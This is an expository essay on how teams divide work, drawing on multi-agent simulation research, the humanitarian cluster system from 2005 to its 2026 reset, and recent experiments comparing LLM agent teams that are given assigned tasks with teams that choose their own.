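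Assignment can also exist without a shared plan. In Grosz and Kraus's account, a group can contract out a task, and the contractor need not care whether the larger project succeeds. Kate and Dan, for example, can hire a floor refinisher who has no interest in the rest of their renovation. A bored lifeguard who is paid by the hour may be in the same position.

### Replacing Sam

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training. An earlier version relied on coordination instructions that programmers had written for particular situations. On a typical mission, one or two scouts flew ahead while the rest of the company waited for their report. Once, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its message. Another time, the orders gave no one the scouting role, and the company again waited indefinitely.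 Tambe's later program, STEAM, weighs the drawbacks of sending each message and replaces team members who fail.

In STEAM, programmers specify how a team's task depends on its members' roles. A task may need every role or just one of several, and one role may depend on another, as pilots flying in formation depend on the lead helicopter. If no one holds an essential role, or its holder fails, the team takes on the repair as a new joint task. Its members look for someone who can fill the role and whose current role isn't critical. A candidate who meets both conditions takes the role, announces this to the team, and drops any earlier commitments that conflict with it.

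In the beach rescue, saving both swimmers requires someone to go in each direction. Sam, who was responsible for the right-hand swimmer, waves to show that he can't go on. (A STEAM agent that fails in its own role likewise reports a threat to the joint task, without declaring the task over.) Ruth can't take over because she is holding the left-hand swimmer's head above water. Mina's watch from the sand is useful but not essential, so she shouts that she is taking the right-hand swimmer and leaves her post. This second assignment keeps the shared plan going and gives Ruth a reason to leave that swimmer to Mina, just as she had a reason to leave him to Sam.

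If two people had been on the sand, these steps might not have ruled out either of them, and both could have gone in. STEAM doesn't include negotiation to settle disagreements. It relies on a team leader whose choices the others follow, and members normally know from the start who the leader is. The division of work is very flexible, but it depends on this one role, which hardly changes.

Tambe lists nine failures of the earlier version and reports that STEAM handles all of them, but STEAM replaced a missing team member in only one case. In that case, no one had the scouting role and another subteam took it. In another, the only scout crashed and could not be replaced, so the company concluded that the mission had failed and flew home. This was better than waiting forever, but nobody scouted the position. Most of the other failures came from agents not keeping each other informed. The results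 show that a team can recognise an empty role and sometimes fill it. They are weaker evidence of how often replacement works, and they come from simulations run by the system's designer.

### Fixed or dynamic?

Assignments settled beforehand are quickest when everything goes as expected, so Ruth and Sam can set off without discussion. Replacing Sam takes longer, because somebody has to notice that he has stopped, work out who is free, and make sure the others know. But fixed roles can cause the longest delays, as they did for the helicopters that waited for a dead scout.

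Dynamic assignment requires more messages, though how many more depends on how the agents decide when to communicate. Tambe compared STEAM teams that always communicated with teams that did so only when the expected benefit outweighed the overhead. The teams that always communicated exchanged 10 to 20 times as many messages, and in one kind of mission they could not run in real time with more than six agents. A team that communicated very little got stuck on its way to the battle position. All these teams used STEAM, so the comparison doesn't measure fixed roles against changing ones. It does suggest that flexible teams can avoid much of the extra communication, but not all of it.

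Whether flexible roles work better than fixed ones depends on how often people fail. Suppose Ruth and Sam each have a 90% chance of saving their swimmer if they just swim, and an 85% chance if they also have to keep looking up and signalling. Assume that one's success doesn't affect the other's. With fixed roles and no replacement, both swimmers survive 81% of the time. If Ruth and Sam signal and Mina can replace either of them, with an 80% chance of success, both swimmers survive about 93% of the time. On a calm day, when the chances are 99% without signalling and 94% with it, fixed roles do slightly better, at about 98% against 97%.

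The rescuers could also settle the replacement in advance by agreeing that Mina will go if anyone raises an arm. This rule is nearly as quick as a fixed role and covers the most likely failure, but somebody has to think of the failure first. Tambe's team began by adding special instructions for each breakdown, but new breakdowns kept appearing as the missions became more complex and involved more agents.

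Fixed roles usually make it easier to tell who should answer for a failure. If Sam is assigned to watch the right-hand swimmer all afternoon and never looks up, the failure is clearly his. With dynamic assignment, responsibility depends on when the task changed hands. Suppose Sam waves, Mina starts swimming a minute later, and the swimmer goes under in between. Sam may say that he had given up the task, and Mina that she hadn't yet taken it.

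A rule for handovers can close much of this gap. The task could remain Sam's until somebody else announces that they have taken it. He would then have to keep waving, or call directly to Mina, even though he can't swim any further. He would be accountable if he failed to get a replacement, and Mina would be accountable if she ignored his signal. A record of announcements would also show who held the task at each moment, as the awards do in Smith's contract net. But the record helps only if people agree in advance on what counts as taking a task, which the plan must also settle.

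### Can a plan that keeps changing settle anything?

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, in *Legality* (2011), extended Bratman's ideas about planning to legal systems. He starts with friends who cook together. As their club grows, they can no longer settle everything by discussion, even if nobody is selfish, so they adopt general policies and give some members authority to plan for others. Shapiro argues that communities need the kind of planning that law provides when they face many serious moral problems whose solutions are complex, contentious or arbitrary. Good people need it too, since they can mean well without knowing which solution to adopt, and they may sincerely disagree about it.

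Not all of this would apply to agents with unlimited knowledge. Complexity is a reason to plan only for agents with limits, because an agent that could work out every consequence at once would not find the problems hard. Agents who know all the facts and want the same outcome would also have less to argue about. The part of Shapiro's case that clearly still applies is the need to settle arbitrary choices, such as which rescuer goes left. Actual teams usually face all of these problems together, and a dispute about the best plan is much more dangerous when the answer is hard to work out and someone is drowning.

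Shapiro also holds that a plan can't serve its purpose if people must answer the question it was meant to settle before they can tell what it requires. If the plan is "whoever is best placed goes right," the rescuers may still argue about who is best placed, which they would avoid if the plan were "Sam goes right."

A critic of dynamic assignment could object that a plan settles nothing if the rescuers may change it at any time. The objection is right about plans that each person may revise alone. If Sam can switch direction whenever he thinks a different arrangement would be better, Ruth has to predict whether he will, and they are back in the regress that the plan was supposed to end.

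Theories of joint action allow less freedom than that. Under a joint persistent goal, agents can't stop just because they suspect that the others have. In STEAM, an agent that takes over a role has to announce it, and the parties to one of Gilbert's joint commitments can cancel it only if they all agree. A plan revised in these ways can still settle who does what, as long as everyone can tell when it has changed without reopening the question of who should go. A raised arm meets this condition, but Sam's private opinion that Mina would do better does not.

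Perfectly informed agents might be able to revise their plan far more often. If Ruth, Sam and Mina all saw the same facts and applied the same rule every second, they could change places together and always know who had which swimmer. Constant switching would still be a mistake. One wave might put Mina in the better position and the next might put Sam there, and if they turned round each time, neither would reach the swimmer. A sensible rule would count the time lost in a handover. If Sam needed another 20 seconds to reach the swimmer and Mina needed 18, but the handover would add five, Sam should keep going.

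## What has assigning lead agencies done for humanitarian relief?

In a real emergency, relief organisations can't calculate exactly when one should take over from another, and they often don't know how many people need help or which roads are open. But they are professionals who talk to each other constantly and broadly want the same thing. Since 2005 they have also used the cluster approach, a system for naming a lead agency for each main kind of relief work. If willingness and communication were enough to divide up the work, naming leads should have changed little.

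### Relief before 2005

*Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005) examined how international relief worked before the change. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who oversees its response to wars and disasters, commissioned the review because the quality of help varied widely between crises. Between February and June 2005, four consultants sent questionnaires, interviewed relief workers and donors, and read earlier evaluations, which were their main source for the views of people receiving aid.

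The consultants found that the running of camps was particularly weak. Running a camp involves choosing a site, negotiating with the authorities, and making sure that water, food, health care and protection reach the people living there. Only 29% of the organisations took part in this work. Nobody clearly saw the job as theirs, and charities ended up responsible for work beyond their competence. The consultants saw this weakness in almost every recent operation, including those in Darfur in western Sudan and after the Indian Ocean tsunami. Like the neighbours who heard the smoke alarm, the organisations had sensible reasons for staying out. Some knew too little about local customs, some feared for their staff, and some thought the government or local groups would do it better.

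The review also allows a rough comparison between refugees, who have crossed a border, and internally displaced people, who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. The two groups may need exactly the same things. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, was responsible for refugees, and the people the consultants questioned took its role for granted. For internally displaced people there was only a "collaborative approach", under which no agency was responsible for any particular need. Adinolfi and colleagues concluded that this approach relied on "goodwill and consensus" and too often depended on the skill of the coordinator in each country. The comparison favours assignment, but assignment isn't the only difference between the groups. Internally displaced people are still under the control of their own government, which may be what they are fleeing.

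Some failures had little to do with who was responsible. A lead agency can direct existing capacity to where it is needed, but appointing one doesn't create more. In Darfur the response fell far short of expectations, and the consultants thought a lack of capacity was a major reason. About 60% of organisations said they could provide water and sanitation in emergencies, but only about 40% took part in such work. Water even had a traditional lead, the UN children's agency UNICEF, and many people thought it hadn't always done the job well.

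### One lead for each area

In September 2005 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which brings together UN agencies, Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies and networks of charities, agreed to name leads for nine areas of relief. IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) gives the list as it stood that December. The list leaves out areas that already had clear leadership, such as food, agriculture and refugees.

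| Area of relief | Global lead |
|---|---|
| Nutrition | UNICEF |
| Health | World Health Organization |
| Water and sanitation | UNICEF |
| Emergency shelter | UNHCR in conflicts; International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) in disasters |
| Camp coordination | UNHCR in conflicts; International Organization for Migration (IOM) in disasters |
| Protection | UNHCR in conflicts; in disasters UNHCR, UNICEF and the UN human rights office agree which of them will lead |
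| Early recovery | UN Development Programme |
| Logistics | World Food Programme |
| Telecommunications | UN relief coordination office, UNICEF and World Food Programme |

In each country, the organisations working in one area of relief form a cluster. The lead agency must make sure the cluster assesses what people need, finds the gaps, gets partners to fill them and applies common standards. It answers for this to the Humanitarian Coordinator, the official who coordinates relief in that country. The lead doesn't have to do all the work itself, and it can't give orders. Each organisation decides how far to take part, and answers to the lead only if it has specifically agreed to.

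The lead of a health cluster therefore has to bring other organisations in and stop them all from going to the same district, whereas a lifeguard's appointment keeps other people out of the water. The lead's job is closer to that of the manager in Smith's contract net, which announces tasks and finds computers to take them on. Organisations divide the work later, inside the cluster, to stay out of each other's way. For example, one charity may agree to run clinics in the north and another in the south.

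The global list also gives agencies a starting point when there is little time to talk. In a major new emergency, the Humanitarian Coordinator should propose leads within 24 hours if possible, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator must make sure relief organisations and donors hear of the decision without delay.

ICVA (2005), an international network of charities, objected to how the responsibilities had been assigned. It complained that the UN had cut up "the pie" and left everyone else to take part or watch. This is a complaint about fairness. An arrangement can settle who does what and still exclude people who should have had a say in it.

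### The provider of last resort

If a critical gap remains after the lead has asked all its partners to fill it, the lead may have to fill it itself. The IASC calls this being the "provider of last resort" and has said that the cluster approach would lose its predictability without it. This duty applies only if the lead can reach the people, the area is safe enough to work in, and there is money for the work. If there is no money, the lead only has to keep trying to raise it. If fighting cuts off access, the lead must keep pressing for it and explain the obstacle to those concerned.

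The lead agency's duty to fill gaps protects well against failures of coordination but poorly against a lack of money or access. A village may have no clinic because two charities each thought the other was opening one. The health lead can discover the mistake at a meeting and ask one of them to go, or open the clinic itself. But if nobody can pay for a clinic, or soldiers won't let anyone through, the lead may fully meet its duty while the village still has no clinic.

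Clusters also overlap, so it may be unclear which lead agency is the provider of last resort for a gap. IASC's June 2008 *Operational Guidance on the Concept of ‘Provider of Last Resort’* settles some of these cases. If a camp has no latrines and nobody will dig them, the duty falls on the lead for water and sanitation, not on the agency coordinating the camp. Where two agencies share the lead of a cluster, the guidance calls for a clear definition of what each must do as a last resort.

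The IFRC accepted fewer responsibilities than the other leads. It agreed to "convene" the shelter cluster in disasters, but it would not take on open-ended obligations, act as provider of last resort or answer to any part of the UN. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a separate body that works mainly in wars, stayed out of the cluster approach.

### Two evaluations

The IASC had asked for an outside evaluation after two years. For *Cluster Approach Evaluation*, Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues (2007) visited Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Uganda, and studied the sudden emergencies from a distance. They interviewed over 400 people and received 334 replies to an online survey. They found that clusters had become better at identifying which services were missing and who could provide them, especially in long-running crises, and that leads had steered partners towards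 the gaps.

But large gaps remained, and most people failed to see the practical relevance of the provider of last resort. Stoddard and colleagues also found no case of a poorly performing lead giving up its role at the Humanitarian Coordinator's request. Goodin wanted towns to replace bad lifeguards through the proper channels. The relief system had such a channel on paper, but there was no sign that it worked. Still, the evaluators judged that, overall, the benefits for work within each area exceeded the costs.

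For the second evaluation, *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report*, Steets, Grünewald and colleagues (2010) studied Chad, Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory and Uganda. They used interviews, visits, documents, a survey and group discussions with people affected by the crises. They found less duplication and a clearer picture of the gaps. Depending on the country, more people were getting help with water and sanitation, nutrition, child protection and some other needs. But leads rarely acted as real providers of last resort, and coordination between clusters was mostly weak, so a need that belonged to two clusters could still go unmet.

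Steets and colleagues estimated that the system cost less than 1% of all humanitarian aid. Global appeals had raised over $57 million for it, and coordination in each country cost several million dollars a year. If coordination takes one dollar in every hundred, it only has to make the other 99 about 1% more effective to justify its cost. However, the estimate probably leaves out much of the time that small charities spend in meetings.

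The harm to local organisations was more serious. Stoddard and colleagues had found no significant gains for local charities, and Steets and colleagues found that clusters largely excluded national and local bodies, partly because agencies often set up clusters without first studying what was already there. In several cases this weakened local capacity and people's sense that the response was their own. If a town has long had a committee in charge of its wells, a water cluster that starts work without it creates the duplication that clusters were meant to prevent. Steets and colleagues pointed out that donors and agencies pay for coordination, whereas the affected countries would suffer from the lack of it. Those countries are also harmed when coordination excludes them.

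Steets and colleagues concluded that the benefits "already slightly outweigh" the costs and shortcomings. Their caution is appropriate because the evidence was mostly qualitative and all six countries had clusters. The evaluators tried to make up for this by looking at regions within those countries where no clusters were active, but they had little information about conditions before clusters arrived and couldn't measure the effect on the people receiving aid. They visited Haiti in October and November 2009, so their findings don't cover the response to the January 2010 earthquake.

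Even if relief did improve, the new assignments may not have been the cause. The global appeals also paid for training and stockpiles, which would have helped without any lead agencies. Clusters gathered scattered information in one place, which would be useful even to a single agency working alone, so part of the benefit came from making up for agencies' limited knowledge.

Relief agencies also compete for money. When clusters took part in deciding which projects got funds, Steets and colleagues found "horse-trading" among members and conflicts of interest for the leads. An agency might stay in a district because leaving would cost it a grant. Some of a lead's work is therefore managing rivalry that wouldn't exist among agents who cared only about the result. Even so, the record suggests that talking isn't always enough to get willing organisations to divide up their work. Before 2005 these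 organisations had meetings, guidelines and an agreement to collaborate, but nobody took charge of the camps.

### Leads in Congo and Pakistan

Both teams of evaluators visited Congo, where some lead agencies differed from those on the global list. According to Stoddard and colleagues, UNICEF led the work on shelter and household goods there by 2007, although the list assigned shelter in conflicts to UNHCR. The country had no separate cluster for camps. UNHCR shared the work on recovery, and the UN peacekeeping mission shared both protection and logistics.

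The IASC allowed such changes. It wanted the leads in each country to follow the global list where possible, but also to reflect which organisations were already there and what they could do. UNICEF also led shelter work in Uganda and the Central African Republic. This fits Goodin's view that an appointment can serve its purpose even if someone else could have had the job. A charity with tents to deliver needs to know whom to call, and UNICEF will do as well as UNHCR if everyone knows that it is the lead.

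For some jobs, though, it matters a great deal who does them. Peacekeepers have vehicles and aircraft, which makes them useful partners in logistics. But they may also be supporting one side in a political settlement, while relief workers need every side to see them as neutral. A village in a war zone might refuse help because of who employs the people offering it. Steets and colleagues warned that close ties between clusters and peacekeeping forces can make strictly humanitarian organisations reluctant to take part.

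Congo was also the only one of the six countries where Steets and colleagues found that the purpose of each coordinating body was clearly defined. In the other five, the clusters had leads, but people could still be unsure at which meeting to make a given decision.

The Pakistan earthquake of October 2005 tested the system a month after the IASC had agreed to it. IOM led on shelter, UNHCR on camps and UNICEF on protection. On the global list that December, the IFRC led on shelter in disasters and IOM led on camps. Stoddard and colleagues recorded clusters in eleven areas of work in Pakistan, from health to telecommunications. They found that agencies in sudden emergencies often struggled to set priorities because they had activated many clusters without asking whether each was necessary. Each additional cluster also adds a lead agency to consult when time is short.

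### Where refugees fit in

The cluster approach left responsibility for refugees with UNHCR. UNHCR states that agencies don't activate clusters in refugee situations, where its own Refugee Coordination Model applies. UNHCR leads the whole response under that model, while several agencies lead different parts of the response under the cluster approach.

The division is clear on paper because it depends on whether people have crossed a border. Relief workers can tell which system applies without first deciding who is worst off. But crossing a border may have little to do with how people live afterwards. If a refugee family and an internally displaced family settle beside the same well, UNHCR plans for the first and the water cluster for the second. UNHCR and the cluster may both pay for a new pump, or each may expect the other to.

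Chaiban and Waaijman (2025), in *The humanitarian Reset*, report that having both systems in one country leads to fragmentation and confusion. UNHCR and the UN relief coordination office agreed on a joint note for such cases in 2014. Chaiban and Waaijman recommend applying it, using clusters where appropriate with a refugee expert alongside them, and appealing jointly for money. ICVA describes the two systems as running side by side or overlapping, and notes that recent funding cuts have hit both equally.

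Steets and colleagues had earlier described a related conflict between agencies that help people according to their legal status and agencies that help according to need. They thought clusters couldn't resolve it. This seems right, since the dispute is partly about each agency's purpose, and a cluster lead can't change another agency's mandate.

### The reset of 2025

By 2012 IASC thought that agencies were setting up clusters too readily. Its *Cluster Coordination Reference Module* (2012) called for activation to be "more strategic, less automatic and time limited", and for coordinators to recommend clusters only where nobody was meeting an identified need. The advice had limited effect. In 2025, Chaiban and Waaijman found that agencies were still often slow to hand coordination back to governments, because enforcement was weak and they had incentives to keep it.

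In response to large funding cuts in 2025, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, Tom Fletcher, wrote to the heads of the IASC's member organisations on 10 March to launch what he called the humanitarian reset. According to the Global Protection Cluster, the reset's aims include simpler clusters, a bigger role for local organisations and a tighter focus on saving lives.

Chaiban, of UNICEF, and Waaijman, of Save the Children, drew up the plan for the clusters. They credited clusters with clearer leadership and stronger standards, and with bringing in over 20,000 national organisations. But they thought the system had become too bureaucratic, too concentrated in capital cities and too dominated by the UN. By then there were eleven global clusters and four specialised groups within protection. They proposed replacing all 15 with eight clusters, for education, food security, health, nutrition, protection,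 water and sanitation, shelter and land, and common services.

Merging fifteen clusters into eight cuts the number of pairs that a need could span from 105 to 28. A displaced family might need a tent, a place in a camp and proof that it owned its old house. Three clusters used to handle these needs, and now one does. But the tent specialists and land lawyers still have to coordinate within the merged cluster.

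Mergers can also cost expertise. Chaiban and Waaijman rejected a single cluster for health and nutrition because the two involve different skills and often different ministries, and they kept shelter separate from water because many people who need clean water don't need shelter. (UNICEF, Chaiban's own agency, has led both nutrition and water since 2005. This doesn't make the reasons bad ones, but agencies have something to lose when a cluster disappears.)

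The Global Nutrition Cluster reports that IASC has since adopted the reduction to eight clusters. The Global Protection Cluster has absorbed its groups for child protection, gender-based violence and mine action, while its housing and land group has moved to the new shelter cluster. The telecommunications cluster held two workshops in December 2025 to prepare for a merger with the logistics cluster during 2026.

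IOM and the IFRC took over the new shelter cluster together in February 2026, according to IFRC (2026). UNHCR, which had shared the lead of the old shelter and camp clusters, is not one of the new leads. Under the 2008 guidance, co-leads should define their duties as providers of last resort. This matters more now because the IFRC refused to accept that duty in 2006. If the two agencies leave these duties vague, each could reasonably expect the other to fill a gap.

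The plan would also change what clusters do within a country. Chaiban and Waaijman want local and national organisations to share the leadership from the start, and they want more coordination by area, where one group deals with everything a district needs, from water to schools. This suits families, whose needs span several sectors, but specialist knowledge becomes a problem again because no district team will have an expert in everything. Chaiban and Waaijman therefore want the sector clusters to support the district groups, with clear rules about who decides what.

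The system is also shrinking. Health Cluster's *Humanitarian Programme Cycle implementation package* describes a drop from 28 to 20 in operations with Humanitarian Coordinators. Eight operations are preparing to wind down, including those in Cameroon, Colombia and Nigeria, which have clusters. Health Cluster (2026) counted 24 health clusters or similar groups still active in the first quarter of 2026.

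When a cluster closes, somebody else has to take over its work. Chaiban and Waaijman warned against closing clusters too early and asked for budgeted transition plans, since a government may inherit the task of finding gaps without the staff to do it. A lead agency handing over its work is much like Sam when he tired halfway to his swimmer, except that an agency that has lost its funding may not be able to keep the task until someone else accepts it.

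## Do AI agents working on one task do better with assigned parts?

Researchers can give copies of one AI model the same job many times, assigning the parts in some teams and letting the agents in others choose their own. This comes close to running the same emergency twice, once with lead agencies and once without, which the evaluators of the cluster approach couldn't do. The copies also don't compete for grants, so rivalry can't explain the results.

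### Teams that choose their own tasks

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). Each team had one to five agents, all copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The team had to write twenty functions (short pieces of code that each do one thing) for a shared program that did mathematics, analysed sales data or drew graphics. Each function had its own file and tests.

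In the first experiment, software divided the functions among the agents before they started and told them not to take each other's. In the second, the agents saw the same list, could message each other, and claimed functions for themselves.

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured each team's speed-up, which is the time a single agent took divided by the time the team took. The median was 1.36 for teams with assigned tasks and 0.88 for teams that chose their own. If a single agent needed 100 minutes, the typical assigned team would need about 74 and the typical self-choosing team about 114, which is slower than one agent working alone. The self-choosing teams also failed more tests along the way, with a median of 19 compared with 4 for the assigned teams.

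Three kinds of conflict help explain the difference. In a concurrent write, two agents edit the same file at once, and one version can wipe out the other. In a rewrite, an agent replaces a file that a teammate wrote in an earlier round. In the third kind, an agent tries to write a function that depends on other functions nobody has written yet. In the first round of one run, three copies of Gemini all claimed the first task on the list, which was to write a function that formats numbers. One copy planned to round to two decimal places, while another planned to round to three.

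The experiment has some weak points. Its main text describes agents silently overwriting each other's work, but the appendix describes a lock that stopped an agent from editing a file while another agent held it. Some of the concurrent writes may therefore have been blocked attempts, which waste time but destroy nothing. (The lock wouldn't prevent rewrites, since a file is free again once the first agent has finished.)

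The assigned teams also had a good plan. Where functions had to come in a fixed order, the software gave the whole chain to one agent. Dealing out a chain of ten functions one by one could have created nine handovers. The plan's quality may account for part of the advantage, but probably not most of it, because the difference was especially large on jobs where 18 of the 20 functions were independent and there was hardly any chain to split.

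The published figures may overstate how well the self-choosing teams did. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that didn't finish in time and left out those that still failed after two more attempts. Only self-choosing teams ran out of time, and they needed 91 retries in total.

Fixed tasks also left agents waiting longer for each other. In each round, agents in assigned teams typically waited 2.64 seconds for the slowest member, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-choosing teams, where quick agents could pick up unfinished work. In one run, a Gemini agent with nothing left to do kept offering to take over a teammate's tasks, and finally said it would "stand by and cheer them on". It needed a way to take over those tasks, something like the handover that let Mina replace Sam.

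Assigning parts can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much extra processors will help, limits the speed-up from *s* agents to 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work they can do in parallel. For five agents, the limit is about 3.6 when 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 when half of it can, and 1.2 when only a fifth can. The assigned teams gained most on the parallel jobs, as the law predicts, though on average they stayed well below the limit.

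### When the parts overlap

Giving each agent its own task may not be enough if the tasks affect each other. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested this with 652 programming jobs based on 12 open-source libraries. Each job requires two new features, and each of two agents writes one in its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's code or instructions. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent also writes both features.

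Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the leading models at the time, succeeded on about 25% of the jobs. A single agent doing both parts succeeded roughly twice as often.

Each of these agents was told from the start which feature it was responsible for. But the two features usually required changes to the same code, and no agent was responsible for the code they shared. In 77% of the jobs, even the reference solutions that human programmers had written for the two features conflicted. The programmers had also written a version that contained both features, so the features were still compatible.

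Larger teams did worse. On 46 of the jobs, which came from only three sets of features and were evidently easier than most, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is to be expected if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The steeper decline suggests that the agents interfered with each other's work.

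Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, where two sets of changes don't fit together as text, for most models, but it made no significant difference to whether the finished code worked. Planning early seemed to reduce conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% of the others.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. Agents that agree on line numbers prevent merge conflicts, but their code can still fail. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the combined program didn't work.

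One response is to divide the work so that the parts affect each other less. *Claim Plane* (2026), which proposes that agents get permission for changes before writing them, describes an earlier system called Co-Coder that uses a graph to divide the work. Each task is a point, and a line joins any two tasks that depend on each other. Co-Coder tries to assign tasks so that few lines connect different agents' tasks. Its designers report gains in accuracy, cost and speed when there are few such lines.

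*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that work should be divided before the agents start, because they work so quickly that a warning about overlapping edits may come too late. It proposes giving agents that work at the same time separate areas of the code, and merging any change to shared code before the work that relies on it. This works only if someone knows in advance which files each task will affect and the agents stay inside their areas.

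### Does a team need a lead?

If nobody can divide the work cleanly beforehand, a lead agent could assign parts and deal with overlaps as they arise. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In the second, they discussed the task as equals. The third had a lead agent, and the fourth had both a lead and discussion among the other agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, and gave each team about the same computing budget as a single agent.

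The results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded about 35% of the time and a team with a lead about 63%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A team might assign one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, when only the third job was necessary. Across all the tasks, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

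Teams with a lead did not consistently do better than teams of equals that discussed the work. Kim and colleagues report average scores for both kinds of team on five of the six kinds of task. Teams with a lead did better in financial analysis and software repair, while teams of equals did better in office work, web research and planning. No difference was larger than about five percentage points. Agents that worked separately did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37%, compared with 47% for a single agent.

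Kim and colleagues also estimated that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a lead. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did, and error amplification didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis included other features of the team. The leads both assigned the work and checked it, so their teams' results can't show the value of assignment alone.

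Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding may matter more as models improve. The best way to avoid a coordination problem may then be to give one agent the whole job, but this works only if the job fits within that agent's time and memory. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a team of eight agents met 16% of the groups of requirements in a set of long software projects, compared with 8% for a single agent. But the team used about 13 times as many tokens, the small units of text in which developers measure a model's work.

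Teams can also do better for reasons unrelated to how they divide the work. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) repeat an objection by Ao and colleagues that a team often takes in more information than the single agent it is compared with. If three analysts read three reports and a lone analyst reads one, we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from good delegation. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by matching tools, instructions and budgets, but a team still has several separate memories, so it can still take in more information. The objection applies less to Mieczkowski and colleagues' comparison of assigned and self-chosen tasks, because both kinds of team had the same number of agents and the same list.

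### What developers report

Experiments usually involve a few agents and a tidy list of tasks, while real projects are less orderly. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues examined over 1,600 records of agent teams and sorted their failures into 14 types. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 79% of the failures came from poor specifications and coordination rather than limitations of the underlying models. That 79% can't all be attributed to unassigned work, because a vague role is also a specification failure. Anthropic's lead agent, for example, assigned work too vaguely when it told several helpers to research the semiconductor shortage.

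*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 problems that developers reported in 21 projects. The most common problems concerned how the software directs agents and runs their tasks. In one example, a manager agent sent instructions in a structured format when the receiving program expected plain text. A better message format would fix this without changing any agent's responsibilities. The study also leaves out reports unrelated to teams of agents, which made up 398 of the 500 in a trial sample from these projects.

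In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, however, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that explicit roles had no detectable effect on agents debating a question together. This isn't surprising, because debaters all work on the same question and need to reach the same answer. They are more like Whiff and Poof, who both have to push, than like Ruth and Sam, who have to split up. The study covered 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 95% of them, the agents failed to recover from an error, and in 83% they had a problem reaching agreement, such as settling on an answer too early. Teams of identical models had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from errors, perhaps because they shared the same blind spots.

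Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, point out that researchers were studying coordination failures among software agents decades before language models. Roles and agreements are now usually stated in ordinary language, which leaves more room for misunderstanding. Evidence about the newer systems is still fairly limited. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers, and only two were mainly about coordination between agents.

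Large teams of agents have also succeeded. Mieczkowski and colleagues mention a group that designed new nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies. Carlini's agents wrote their compiler with no agent assigning the work, although they collided when they all hit the same bug. Letting agents choose their own tasks seems to work best when there are many separate ones.

Developers also have to manage handovers, as relief agencies do when a cluster closes. Du and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic, a new coding session has no memory of the last one, so if an agent leaves work unfinished without notes, the next agent has to guess what was done. Structured handovers help but take extra work.

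### Is the gap closing?

CooperBench tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start of 2026, and newer models have since done the same jobs. The table shows the share of jobs that succeeded. The figures for the newer models come from Du and colleagues.

| Model | Jobs | One agent | Two equals | Team with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 652 | roughly 50% | about 25% | not tested |
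| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 55% | 28% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 652 | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% |

With GPT-5.5, two agents working as equals reached about nine-tenths of a single agent's success rate, whereas earlier pairs had reached only half. This large improvement may not be due to the model alone, because the newer pairs could also share their work through git, a standard tool for tracking and merging changes to code. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents did not improve in this way and still succeeded half as often as one agent (13 jobs against 26).

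The team with a lead did better than either. Each member of a pair worked on one feature, but the lead could take responsibility for how the features fitted together. The team also had a shared task list and a place for notes, so the lead may not account for all of the difference.

Some of the failures came from faulty tests in the benchmark. Du and colleagues judge 183 of the 652 jobs unfair. One job, for example, requires the exact error message "Editing failed", which isn't in the instructions. Without the disputed jobs, GPT-5.5's scores rise to 66% for one agent, 59% for two equals and 74% for a team with a lead. Faulty tests therefore explain why some of the original scores were so low, but not why two equals do worse than a single agent.

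Du and colleagues' system, Relic, helps pairs do better without giving them a lead agent. When agents keep running into the same problem, they can propose a rule, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code. If the team adopts the rule, software enforces it. With Claude Opus 4.6, a pair using Relic completed 28 of the 47 jobs, two more than a single agent and 15 more than an ordinary pair.

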